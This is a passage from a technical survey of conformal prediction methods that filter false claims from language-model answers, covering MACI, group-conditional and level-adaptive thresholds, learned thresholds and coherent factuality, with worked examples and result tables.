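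$$R(c) = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{j}\ \text{sim}(x,d_j)\cdot\text{sim}(c,d_j)\Big)$$

Suppose one document has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.6 to the claim, for a product of 0.48. Another has similarities of 0.4 and 0.9, for a product of 0.36. The claim's score is the larger product, 0.48. A document that closely matches the claim therefore adds little if it has nothing to do with the question. Once the system has the lists of similarities, computing the score takes only simple arithmetic and no further language-model calls.

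The score measures relevance as much as truth, and the similarity it relies on is a weak test of truth. One test question asked how soon someone can take Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller acetaminophen, after a cocktail. The claim that no exact waiting time is specified scored 0.231, just below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target, so the filter deleted it even though it was factual. A claim that Britain's National Health Service considers a small amount of alcohol usually safe with the drug scored 0.472 and stayed. A reader might well want to know that no exact waiting time is specified, though Feng and colleagues count the removal of less relevant claims as a benefit.

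Feng and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: FActScore biographies, PopQA and HotpotQA questions about facts in Wikipedia, and MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled the claims. The baseline, Conformal-LLM, was Mohri and Hashimoto's method with the language model's stated confidence as the score. Both methods met or exceeded the targets, which ranged from 60% to 95%.

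The paper's main result is that Conformal-RAG kept up to 60% more high-quality claims than the baseline at the same target. For biographies at an 85% target, Conformal-RAG kept 91.1% of all claims, high-quality or not, while the baseline kept 13.2%.

Better scoring probably explains only part of this gap. Feng and colleagues say the baseline relies on the model's own knowledge, and they attribute part of Conformal-RAG's success to retrieval, which led to fewer false claims before filtering. At the lower targets, their filter could keep essentially every claim. An experiment would have to apply both scores to the same answers generated with retrieval to isolate the effect of the scoring.

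### MACI and the product rule

In the methods described so far, each calibration answer contributes only the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, argue that this makes the threshold too sensitive to scoring mistakes. If a scorer mistakenly gives one false claim a score of 0.99, that answer's safe threshold is 0.99, however well the scorer rated the other 20 claims. When enough calibration answers contain such a mistake, the overall threshold rises and the filter deletes many true claims from new answers.

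A single threshold also doesn't account for how many claims pass it. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities and the threshold is 0.95. An answer whose only claim scores 0.92 loses that claim, although keeping it would carry an 8% risk of error. If an answer has 30 claims that each score 0.96, all of them are kept, although the chance that they are all true is about 29% if they are independent.

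Noh and colleagues' method, MACI, therefore considers the surviving claims together. They first work out what an ideal filter would do if it knew the exact probability that each claim is true. It would sort the claims from most to least probable, giving p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, and multiply the probabilities one by one. It would then keep the largest number of claims k for which

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k \ \ge\ \tau$$

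where τ is a cut-off equal to the target coverage. The table applies the rule to six hypothetical claims.

| Claims kept | Probability of the last claim | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.941 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.894 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.805 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.563 |

The filter keeps three claims at a 90% target and five at 80%. In the earlier examples, it would keep the single claim at 0.92 but only two of the 30 claims at 0.96.

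Keeping three claims gives 94.1% coverage, which is above the user's 90% target, while keeping four gives 89.4%, which is slightly below it. The ideal rule includes the fourth claim at random with a probability of 87%, which brings average coverage to exactly 90%. As a result, the same answer can be left with three claims on one occasion and four on another. If the product for the whole answer is above the target, the filter keeps every claim and coverage exceeds the target.

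### What the independence assumption does

Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all the claims are true only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability that the others are. Under that assumption, the rule keeps as many claims as possible while giving every answer the same chance of being free of errors.

Errors often occur together. Suppose two claims depend on the same identification of a person, so that both are true with a probability of 0.9 and both are false otherwise. The product of their individual probabilities is only 0.81, so at a target of 85%, the rule would delete one of them unnecessarily. The product can also be too high. Two contradictory claims might each have a probability of 0.5, which gives a product of 0.25, even though they can't both be true.

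Noh and colleagues tested the assumption that claims can be treated separately by comparing scoring each claim alone with showing the scorer all the claims in an answer at once. They divided medical questions into three groups by the risk of false claims, which they estimated from features such as length and absolute wording. At a 90% target, retention in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups was 52%, 46% and 41% with separate scoring, and 52%, 47% and 38% with joint scoring. They conclude that treating claims separately works well enough in practice. However, the test doesn't show that the errors are independent, because joint scoring still produces one score per claim rather than a probability that several claims are all true.

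### Calibrating the product

The exact probabilities are unknown, so MACI estimates them and calibrates the cut-off. For each labelled answer, it finds the lowest cut-off at which no false claim survives. Apart from the random step, this cut-off is the product of the scores from the top of the ranking down to and including the first false claim. If the third claim in the table were false, the safe cut-off would be 0.941. MACI then chooses a cut-off for new answers that is high enough for about 90% of the calibration answers, as the ordinary procedure does with safe thresholds. It does this separately for each group of questions.

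The coverage guarantee therefore still follows from the usual ranking argument, which doesn't require independence or accurate probabilities. If the models are overconfident, calibration sets a higher cut-off, so a 90% target might need a cut-off of 0.98.

The product reduces the influence of the first false claim, because the claims ranked above it now affect the result too, but doesn't remove it. The first false claim still determines where the multiplication stops. If an invented fact ranks first with a score of 0.99, the safe cut-off is 0.99, the same as before.

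The paper's appendix gives a different formula for the implementation, one that multiplies 1 − p instead of p and starts with the least confident claims. Noh and colleagues present the two calculations as equivalent, but the products can rank answers differently, so it is unclear which rule produced the measured results.

A separate experiment compared the product of the scores with other ways of combining them. Averaging the scores did almost as well in many cases. At a 90% target, the average kept 52%, 46% and 36% of claims in the three risk groups, while the product kept 52%, 46% and 41%.

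### The ensemble of models

In MACI, three language models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3) each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and the claim's score is a weighted average of their estimates. Noh and colleagues found that the models often rejected different false claims, so one model can lower the score of a false claim that another would have accepted.

The weights on the three models' scores are chosen using labelled answers kept separate from the calibration set. They are set to let through as few false claims as possible while keeping a fixed share of the true ones. In tests, the weighted average let through fewer false claims than a simple average, which did better than a single model. Retention also rose as the ensemble grew from one model to three.

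A theorem in the paper links the accuracy of the scores to retention. It limits how far retention with estimated scores can differ from retention with perfect ones:

$$\text{difference in retention} \ \le\ C \times (\text{mean squared error})^{\beta/(\beta+2)}$$

C is a constant, and β is larger when few claims have true probabilities near the threshold. With β = 1, the mean squared error must fall to an eighth of its value to halve the limit. The proof applies to a fixed threshold on individual claims rather than to the product rule, so it supports using better scores but does not predict MACI's retention.

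### MACI's results

Noh and colleagues used 2,000 answers from each of three datasets. The medical answers in MedLFQA have about 17 claims each, the biographies in WikiBio have about 27, and the answers to specialists' questions in ExpertQA have about six. In each of 30 repetitions, they used 1,500 answers for calibration and 500 for testing. The two baselines, both using frequency scores, were Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which has a single threshold, and Cherian and colleagues' filter, whose threshold varies with the question. Each cell in the table gives coverage first and retention second.

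| Dataset | Target | Single threshold | Varying threshold | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 80% | 80%, 6% | 81%, 56% | 80%, 71% |
| MedLFQA | 90% | 90%, 2% | 90%, 31% | 90%, 50% |
| MedLFQA | 95% | 95%, 1% | 95%, 18% | 95%, 30% |
| WikiBio | 80% | 81%, 2% | 79%, 19% | 81%, 43% |
| WikiBio | 90% | 90%, 1% | 89%, 11% | 90%, 25% |
| WikiBio | 95% | 95%, 1% | 93%, 6% | 95%, 13% |
| ExpertQA | 80% | 91%, 13% | 85%, 18% | 80%, 45% |
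| ExpertQA | 90% | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 90%, 15% |
| ExpertQA | 95% | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 95%, 10% |

On medical answers and biographies, MACI kept far more claims than either baseline at similar coverage, but it still deleted three-quarters of the biographies' claims at a 90% coverage target. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote both sets of answers and also labelled their claims.

MACI's advantage at 90% was small on ExpertQA, where human experts had labelled the claims. It kept 15% of claims, compared with 13% for the single threshold, at almost the same coverage. The 15% may be a misprint, because the paper also reports retention of 21% or 22% for each of the three subject areas that make up the dataset.

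The single-threshold results look unusually poor. That filter kept 2% of the biographies' claims at an 80% target, while Mohri and Hashimoto's version kept about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies. Weaker answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo probably account for part of the difference. Tied scores may account for more, since Mohri and Hashimoto broke ties with a second scorer. On ExpertQA, the single threshold's coverage stayed at 91% even when the target was 95%, which should not happen with a correctly calibrated filter. Noh and colleagues describe this baseline as keeping claims that score exactly at the threshold, so no threshold can remove a false claim that has the highest possible score.

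In one experiment on the medical questions, all three filters used the same frequency scores so that the effect of the calibration method could be separated from that of the ensemble. The table shows retention at a 90% target, and its last column gives MACI's results with its usual ensemble.

| Risk of false claims | Single threshold | Varying threshold | MACI, frequency scores | MACI, ensemble |
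|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 41% | 49% | 52% |
| Medium | 3% | 39% | 46% | 46% |
| High | 1% | 22% | 36% | 41% |

Most of MACI's advantage remained without the ensemble, which added at most five percentage points. The product rule may not account for all of the remaining advantage, because MACI, unlike the single-threshold filter, also calibrated each risk group separately.

Noh and colleagues also tested SelfCheck, an earlier method that compares an answer with resampled answers. They used a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of a calibrated one. On WikiBio, SelfCheck kept 97% of claims, but only 12% of the filtered biographies had no false claims.

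MACI was faster than the varying-threshold filter in a timing test. It scored a biography in 1.2 seconds instead of 3.25, because it rates the existing claims without generating new answers. Calibration took about 3 seconds instead of 10. For 500 biographies, the total was about 10 minutes, compared with 27. But the test used only Llama-3.3-70B to produce the scores, not the full ensemble of three models. At the same speed, running all three one after another would take about 30 minutes. Running them in parallel would avoid most of the delay, but the user would still pay for three sets of model calls.

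## Experiments on thresholds that vary with the question

A filter can meet a 90% target on average and still fail far more often on some subjects than on others. Suppose 80 of every 100 questions are about famous people and 20 are about obscure ones. If coverage is 95% for the famous people and 70% for the obscure ones, overall coverage is exactly on target:

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.70 = 0.90$$

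Six of the ten faulty answers are about obscure people, who account for only a fifth of the questions.

The single threshold causes the gap because a model makes more mistakes about obscure people, so more of their biographies contain a false claim with a high score. A threshold of 0.7 might remove every false claim from 95% of the biographies of famous people but only 70% of those of obscure people. Lowering it to 0.6 for famous people and raising it to 0.9 for obscure people might bring both groups to 90%, which would make the biographies of famous people longer and those of obscure people shorter.

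The marginal guarantee allows much larger gaps than this one. At a 90% target, a group that makes up 20% of the questions could have coverage as low as 50%, and a group that makes up 10% could have no coverage at all. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

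A group-conditional guarantee rules this out for groups that the user names in advance. For every named group G, it requires

$$P(\text{no false claim survives} \mid \text{question in } G) \ge 1-\alpha$$

### Why no filter can guarantee every question

Ideally, a method would give a 90% guarantee for each individual question, but none can do so without making further assumptions or returning almost nothing. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs of this for methods that predict a range of numbers. To meet such a guarantee, these methods must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every case that doesn't recur. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) likewise describes the resulting prediction sets as trivial.

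A similar argument works for claim filters. Suppose a user asks about someone who doesn't appear in the calibration set. The model may be as reliable about this person as about anyone else, or its answer may describe a namesake, with every claim false. The calibration set, the claims and the scores could be the same in both cases. To guarantee 90% coverage in the second case, the filter has to return an empty answer at least 90% of the time. Because its inputs are the same in the first case, it has to return an empty answer just as often there.

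The argument fails if the same questions recur, because the user could then calibrate each question separately. It also fails if similar questions are known to have similar error rates, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

A weaker goal is to protect every group above a certain size without specifying the groups. If a group makes up at least a share δ of the questions, an ordinary filter with an error level of αδ is enough, because even if all the errors fell on that group, its error rate would be at most αδ/δ = α. Meeting a 90% target in every group that makes up at least 10% of the questions therefore requires an overall target of 99%. If each claim in an answer is independently 99% likely to be true, the stricter target reduces the number of claims the filter can keep from ten to one. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better for numerical predictions.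 Practical methods therefore protect a limited list of groups or features.

### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to divide the calibration answers into groups and run the ordinary procedure in each one. A question about a film, for example, gets a threshold calibrated only on answers to film questions. The earlier proof applies within each group. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, and MACI and Conformal-RAG both calibrate this way.

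Splitting the calibration answers into groups leaves fewer in each, so coverage within a group varies more. With 1,000 answers and a 90% target, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. If the user splits them into 20 groups of 50, the standard deviation within each group is about 4.1 points.

The groups also can't overlap, because each might have a different threshold. A female footballer from Japan, for example, belongs with women, athletes and people from Asia. Giving every combination its own threshold solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four levels of fame, four regions, two sexes and two yes-or-no attributes make 128 combinations. With 1,000 calibration answers, that leaves about eight for each, fewer than the nine that a 90% target needs.

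### Fitting a threshold to features of the question

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, instead calculate the threshold from features of the question and answer. They build on a general method from Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. A hypothetical version for biographies might be

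$$g(x) = 0.55 + 0.30 \times [\text{obscure}] + 0.05 \times [\text{athlete}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise. A famous politician gets a threshold of 0.55, an obscure politician 0.85 and an obscure athlete 0.90. The groups overlap, and the procedure has to estimate only three numbers.

It estimates them with quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits a line through the middle of the data, while quantile regression fits one that a chosen share of the data falls below. It does this by minimising the pinball loss, which for a fitted threshold g and a safe threshold r is

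$$\ell_\alpha(g, r) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(r-g) & \text{if } r \ge g \\ \alpha\,(g-r) & \text{if } r < g \end{cases}$$

At α = 0.1, the loss for a fitted threshold that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. The total loss is therefore lowest when about 90% of the safe thresholds lie at or below the fitted ones.

Fitting the formula to the calibration answers alone would give it a small advantage on those answers, and coverage on new ones could fall short. In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues found noticeable shortfalls when the number of features was 5 to 10% of the number of calibration examples. Their remedy is to include the new answer in the fit. Its safe threshold is unknown, so the method considers every possible value S:

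$$\hat g_S = \arg\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n+1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\alpha\big(g(x_i), r_i\big) + \ell_\alpha\big(g(x_{\text{new}}), S\big)\right]$$

The threshold for the new answer is the largest S that is no higher than its own fitted value:

$$q(x_{\text{new}}) = \sup\{\,S : S \le \hat g_S(x_{\text{new}})\,\}$$

If the only feature is a constant, the fitted formula is a single number and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

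The guarantee holds for athletes, for example, because of how the coefficients are fitted. If the fit includes the new answer with its true safe threshold, at least 90% of the safe thresholds for answers about athletes must be at or below their fitted values. Otherwise, raising the athlete coefficient would reduce the total loss, which the fit already minimizes. The fit treats the new answer like the others, so if the new answer is about an athlete, its safe threshold also has at least a 90% chance of being at or below its fitted value, in which case no false claim survives.

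The guarantee of at least 1 − α then holds for every group with its own feature, even when groups overlap. In the hypothetical formula, it holds for athletes and for obscure people, but not for obscure athletes as a separate group, which would need its own feature.

If the safe thresholds have no ties, Gibbs and colleagues also prove an upper limit:

$$P(\text{covered} \mid G) \le 1-\alpha+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(G)}$$

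With ten groups and 1,000 calibration answers, coverage for a group that makes up 10% of questions could exceed the target by up to ten percentage points. With 5,000 calibration answers, the limit falls to two points. Extra coverage usually means deleting more claims, so defining many small groups can shorten answers. A randomised version of the method gives each group exactly the target coverage, 1 − α.

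### Lowering the promise to keep more claims

Even the right threshold for a group may leave very little text. Cherian and colleagues also developed a level-adaptive method, which keeps more of the answer but lowers the guaranteed probability that it contains no false claims. The user sets a target share of claims to keep, such as 70%. The method uses separate data to learn a function α(x), which estimates the error level needed to reach that target for a question with features x. The guaranteed probability might be 85% for a question about a common drug and 50% for one about a rare disease.

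The method then fits the thresholds as before, but uses α(x) in place of the fixed α in the pinball loss. The guarantee becomes

$$E\Big[f(x)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{covered}\} - (1-\alpha(x))\big)\Big] = 0$$

for every f that is a feature in the fit or a weighted sum of features. With a constant f, this means that average coverage equals the average promise. With an f that marks a group, the same holds within that group.

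A useful promise also has to be calibrated. About 60% of the answers that come with a 60% promise, for instance, should contain no false claim. The example below shows why matching the overall average isn't enough.

| Promise | Answers | Clean answers if calibrated | Clean answers in an uncalibrated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 40 | 34 | 30 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72 |

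Both systems have the same average stated probability and the same overall coverage. But in the uncalibrated system, answers with a stated probability of 85% are clean only 75% of the time, while those with a stated probability of 50% are clean 70% of the time. Adding features that indicate which range the stated probability falls in, such as 50 to 60%, prevents this mismatch, because average coverage then has to match the average stated probability within each range.

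### Boosting the scores

Cherian and colleagues' other technique, boosting, combines several scores into one and chooses the weights that keep the most claims. The example below uses two answers, each with one true and one false claim, and combines frequency scores with a model's probabilities.

| Claim | Frequency | Model's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, true claim | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
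| Answer 1, false claim | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Answer 2, true claim | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Answer 2, false claim | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

With either score alone, removing both false claims requires a threshold of 0.80, which also removes one of the true claims. With the average of the two scores, a threshold of 0.55 removes both false claims and keeps both true ones.

Boosting adjusts the weights directly to increase retention. It calibrates a threshold with the current weights, measures how many claims survive, and changes the weights to keep more. Each change alters the scores and therefore the threshold, so the algorithm has to calculate how the threshold will move. A standard classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones would also produce weights, but it would treat every mistake alike, whereas retention depends mostly on the few false claims with the highest scores. As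 with any trained scorer, boosting must use different answers from the final calibration.

### The 2024 experiments

On medical questions at α = 0.1, the filter kept an average of 39% of claims with boosting and 24% without it. Boosting therefore preserved about 60% more claims at the same α, but the filter still removed most claims on average. When Cherian and colleagues instead aimed to keep 70% of claims, the guaranteed probability of correctness ranged from about 50% to 85%. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

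A 50% chance that all the remaining claims are true can mean that each claim is much more reliable than 50%. The medical answers have about 17 claims each, so around 12 remain at 70% retention. If the claims were independent and equally reliable, a 50% chance that all 12 are true would mean that each is about 94% reliable. An 85% chance would mean that each is about 99% reliable.

In a second experiment, Cherian and colleagues used 8,516 biographies and counted an answer as covered if it kept no more than three false claims. They broke down the results by the number of views each person's Wikipedia page had received. Noh and colleagues also compared coverage by page views when they tested MACI, but they counted an answer as covered only if it kept no false claims. The table gives the measured coverage for people with few and many page views.

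| Target | Page views | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues' conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Few | 74% | 79% |
| 80% | Many | 85% | 81% |
| 90% | Few | 87% | 88% |
| 90% | Many | 91% | 92% |
| 95% | Few | 94% | 92% |
| 95% | Many | 95% | 95% |

At the 80% target, the conditional method cut the gap between the two groups from 11 points to two. At 90% the gap was the same as with a single threshold, and at 95% it was larger. The method's overall coverage at the 95% target was also below the theorem's lower bound, possibly because of tied scores.

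Noh and colleagues also divided the medical questions by whether they asked for information, an interpretation or advice on what to do. At an 80% target, the conditional method's coverage was 76%, 84% and 85% for these groups. They argue that a weighted sum of simple features can't capture groups that depend on what a question means. But the method guarantees coverage only for groups that have their own feature, so a user who could classify the questions could extend the guarantee to these groups by adding a feature for each.

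### Is a moving promise good enough?

Noh and colleagues argue that medicine, law and other high-stakes uses need a fixed guarantee, which makes error levels that change with the question unsuitable. To show how much coverage is lost, they set the level-adaptive method to keep about as many claims as MACI did at a 90% target. On the biographies, the level-adaptive method kept 26% of claims with 72% coverage, while MACI kept 28% with 90% coverage. The level-adaptive method's coverage was similar for all three popularity groups, between 71% and 74%.

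The 72% coverage doesn't show that the level-adaptive method missed its targets, because its targets were lower too. The comparison with MACI also provides little evidence about the effect of varying the target, since MACI used different scores and combined them differently. With the level-adaptive method's own scores, a fixed 90% target would have deleted more claims.

Because the scores are imperfect, a strict filter has to delete many accurate and valuable claims. Cherian and colleagues therefore prefer to let the guarantee vary with the question, weakening it where necessary to keep the answer useful. For example, a doctor can check a detailed answer marked "60%" before acting on it, but can do nothing with an empty answer that meets a 90% target.

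This reasoning depends on readers seeing the number and acting on it. If software passes the answers straight to patients, or if staff stop noticing whether the label is 85% or 50%, the lower promises only lead to more errors. Where a regulator or contract requires 90% for every group of patients, a promise of 60% fails the requirement even if it is calibrated. A hospital could still use the level-adaptive method if it showed only answers with a promise of at least 90% and sent the rest to a person. The answers shown would be clean at the promised rate as long as the fit includes a feature that marks them, but there might be few of them.

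### Liu and Wu's 77 groups

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) tested many overlapping groups at once. They asked two small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, to write a biography of each of 8,541 people from Natural Questions. Llama's biographies averaged 24 claims and Mistral's averaged 35. An automatic checker built around Llama 2 labelled the claims using Wikipedia.

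Liu and Wu defined the groups using five attributes from Wikidata, a public database: region, sex or gender, whether the person played professional sport, whether they had an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many facts Wikidata held about them, which served as a measure of how much information about them was available online. Single attributes and pairs of attributes made 77 groups. Liu and Wu left out any group with less than 5% of the test biographies. They calibrated on 80% of the people, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

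The experiments compared two ordinary methods with versions that took account of the groups. One group-aware version started with a single threshold for all answers. At each step, the algorithm found the group with the largest coverage error, weighted by the group's size, and gave its members a threshold calculated from that group alone. It stopped when further changes no longer helped. The other comparison used quantile regression on the claim scores, with and without group features. The regression was fitted without the new answer, so it lacked the exact guarantee that Gibbs and colleagues prove.

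All the methods met their targets overall. Within groups, the ordinary methods missed their targets by an average of up to ten percentage points in some settings, and adding group information reduced the average error with both models and all three scorers. The table shows average errors in percentage points at a 90% target with frequency scores, first for the five groups whose error fell most with group information and then for the five whose error rose most.

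| Model | Method | Five largest gains | Five largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Single threshold, then repaired | 3.3 → 1.8 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Mistral | Single threshold, then repaired | 3.6 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| Llama 2 | Regression, then with group features | 5.8 → 1.9 | 1.8 → 2.7 |
| Mistral | Regression, then with group features | 7.3 → 1.7 | 2.0 → 3.0 |

With regression, the error for people with few facts in Wikidata fell from 5.6 to 1.7 points with Llama and from 6.6 to 1.2 with Mistral. The gains from repairing a single threshold are harder to distinguish from chance. The smallest groups had about 85 test biographies, and at that size chance alone produces an average error of two to three points in a single split. Picking the five largest gains after seeing the results also makes them look larger.

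When Liu and Wu added group information, the balance between groups improved, while the number of claims kept per biography and the share of non-empty answers hardly changed. Some biographies became longer. In one example, chosen because all the surviving claims were true, the single threshold kept only the actor Henry Cavill's birthplace. The repaired version kept four claims, and the regression with group features kept nine.

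The gains disappeared on a smaller set, the 683 people from FActScore. With 546 biographies for calibration and 137 for testing, group information made almost no difference to the errors. A group containing 5% of the people would have had about 27 calibration answers and seven test answers, too few to set a reliable threshold or to tell whether the threshold worked.

### A threshold learned from the question's wording

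*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii and colleagues, April 2026) predicts the right threshold from the wording of the question, without requiring the user to name any groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) also varies the threshold with the question, but for sets of whole answers.

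Rubashevskii and colleagues score claims by uncertainty, so a higher number means a less reliable claim and the filter keeps claims below a limit. A language model first turns the question into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard statistical technique compresses the list to 32. A small neural network, trained with the pinball loss on one set of labelled answers, uses these to predict a limit τ(x) for the question. A second set of labelled answers supplies a correction q that applies to all questions. The filter keeps a claim with uncertainty u(c) if

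$$\frac{u(c)}{\tau(x)} \le q$$

Suppose the network predicts limits of 0.4 for a question about an invention and 0.2 for one about a landmark, and q is 0.9. The actual limits are then 0.36 and 0.18. If the network's predictions are too high overall, the second set of answers lowers q to compensate.

The correction restores the marginal guarantee no matter how poorly the network predicts. The guarantee doesn't extend to individual questions or categories, so any improvement for those depends on how accurately the network predicts.

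The tests used 300 answers in each of eight categories. Three small models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o labelled the claims. The table shows average coverage over 100 random splits for Google's Gemma-3 12B at an 80% target. Cherian and colleagues' method used boosted scores and a feature for each category.

| Category | Single threshold | Learned from wording | Threshold per category | Cherian and colleagues |
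|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 79% | 82% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Average distance from target | 6.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |

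The single threshold left a false claim in more than a third of the answers about artworks, while the learned threshold brought every category within about two points of the target. Mistral 7B showed a similar but smaller improvement, with the average distance from the target falling from 3.6 points to 0.9. At a 95% target, the average distance fell from 1.9 points to 0.6, and coverage for landmarks rose from 91% to 95%.

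A separate threshold per category, the oldest remedy, came closest to the target in all three comparisons. When every question's category is known and each category has 300 labelled answers, there seems to be little reason to use anything more complex. The learned threshold is for cases where the categories are unknown. These tests may overstate how well it works, because the eight kinds of question differ clearly in wording and form well-separated clusters in the representation the network uses, which may not be true of everyday questions.

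Cherian and colleagues' method overshot the target in every category and deleted 85 to 93% of Gemma's claims, while the learned threshold deleted 79 to 89%. Rubashevskii and colleagues attribute the overshoot to enforcing a minimum for every group when data are limited. This is consistent with the upper limit given earlier, under which coverage could exceed the target by about six points with eight equal groups and 1,000 calibration answers.

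The averages also don't show that the learned threshold's results vary more from one calibration set to another. Its coverage for a category typically had a standard deviation of about six percentage points between splits, compared with about four for the single threshold. For artworks, the improvement far outweighs the extra variation. For landmarks, Gemma's single threshold was already on target, so a user with only one calibration set would probably do better to keep it.

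None of these thresholds kept much text. Gemma's answers kept an average of 4.8 claims with the learned threshold and 4.6 with the single threshold, and both filters deleted about 81% of the true claims. The learned threshold deleted more claims about artworks and fewer about inventions, but the total hardly changed. The scorer was weak. It scored 0.24 on Gemma's answers on a measure of how well it picked out false claims, where random guessing scored 0.14 and a perfect scorer would get 1.

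## Experiments on claims that depend on one another

A filter that judges each claim separately can keep true claims while removing the claims that support them. Suppose someone asks for the area of a rectangle that has a perimeter of 30 metres and is twice as long as it is wide. A model answers in four steps, and a scorer rates each one.

| Step | Depends on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the width is w, the length is 2w | The question | 0.9 |
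| 2. The perimeter is 6w = 30, so w = 5 | Step 1 | 0.5 |
| 3. The length is 2w = 10 | Steps 1 and 2 | 0.8 |
| 4. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square metres | Steps 2 and 3 | 0.7 |

All four steps are true. With a threshold of 0.6, the filter deletes step 2 and keeps the rest. The filtered answer contains no false claim, so it counts as covered, but it doesn't explain why the length is 10. A student checking steps 3 and 4 would have to work out the missing step first.

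### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, propose a stricter standard for such answers. A list of steps is coherently factual if each step follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. In the example, a list containing only steps 1, 3 and 4 fails this test. Step 1 alone passes, as do steps 1 and 2 together and the full solution.

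The standard leaves "follows from" to the annotator's judgement, because a mathematician may accept a jump in reasoning that a schoolchild would not. It also doesn't require the steps to be relevant to the question.

To apply the standard, the method needs a graph showing which steps support which. Each step is a point with an arrow to every step that uses it. A step's ancestors are all the steps it relies on, directly or indirectly. For each possible threshold, the method deletes the steps that score below it and then any remaining step that has lost an ancestor.

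| Minimum score | Steps that score high enough | Steps left after checking support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The sets in the last column, plus the empty answer, are the candidate answers. Another way to get the same candidates is to lower each step's score to that of its weakest ancestor:

$$s'(c) = \min\{\,s(c),\ s(a) \text{ for every ancestor } a \text{ of } c\,\}$$

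Step 2 therefore limits steps 3 and 4 to a score of 0.5.

Calibration then works as it does for the ordinary filter, except that a labelled answer's safe threshold is the lowest one where the candidates at that threshold and all higher thresholds are coherently factual.

Coverage of at least 1 − α requires only exchangeability, so it holds even if the graphs are poor. A bad graph produces incoherent candidates in the calibration set too, which raises the threshold. But the guarantee holds only if annotators judge the candidates without relying on the graph to show what supports a step. Otherwise, the graph's mistakes end up in the labels.

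The upper bound on coverage does depend on the graph. It requires two conditions for any set of steps that includes all its ancestors. If the set has a coherent order, every order the graph allows must be coherent. If it has no coherent order, adding steps must never produce one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also assume for this bound that every original answer contains an error.

The basic score is Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score. A second version averages each step's frequency score with the median score of the steps that depend on it. In the rectangle example, steps 3 and 4 have a median score of 0.75, so step 2's score rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The whole solution would then be kept at a threshold of 0.6.

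### Results on MATH and FELM

For the main experiment, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused the GPT-4 solutions to MATH problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. They showed GPT-4o a few examples and asked it to draw a graph for each solution. Annotators then labelled the solutions in two ways. The less laborious way was to judge whether each step would be true if its ancestors in the graph were true. The other was to judge the coherence of each candidate answer directly, without the graph.

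The researchers set thresholds with the labels that were easier to collect and measured coverage with the direct ones. Coverage stayed within the theoretical bounds at every target. This result is better evidence than the usual coverage curve from random splits, because misleading graphs could have lowered coverage below the target.

At 90% coverage, the filter kept about 80% of the claims (80% or more according to the paper's abstract, close to 80% according to its results section). At 85% coverage, it kept nearly 90%. With the second scoring method, it kept at least 40% however high the coverage. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which aims only for true claims, missed the targets for coherent answers.

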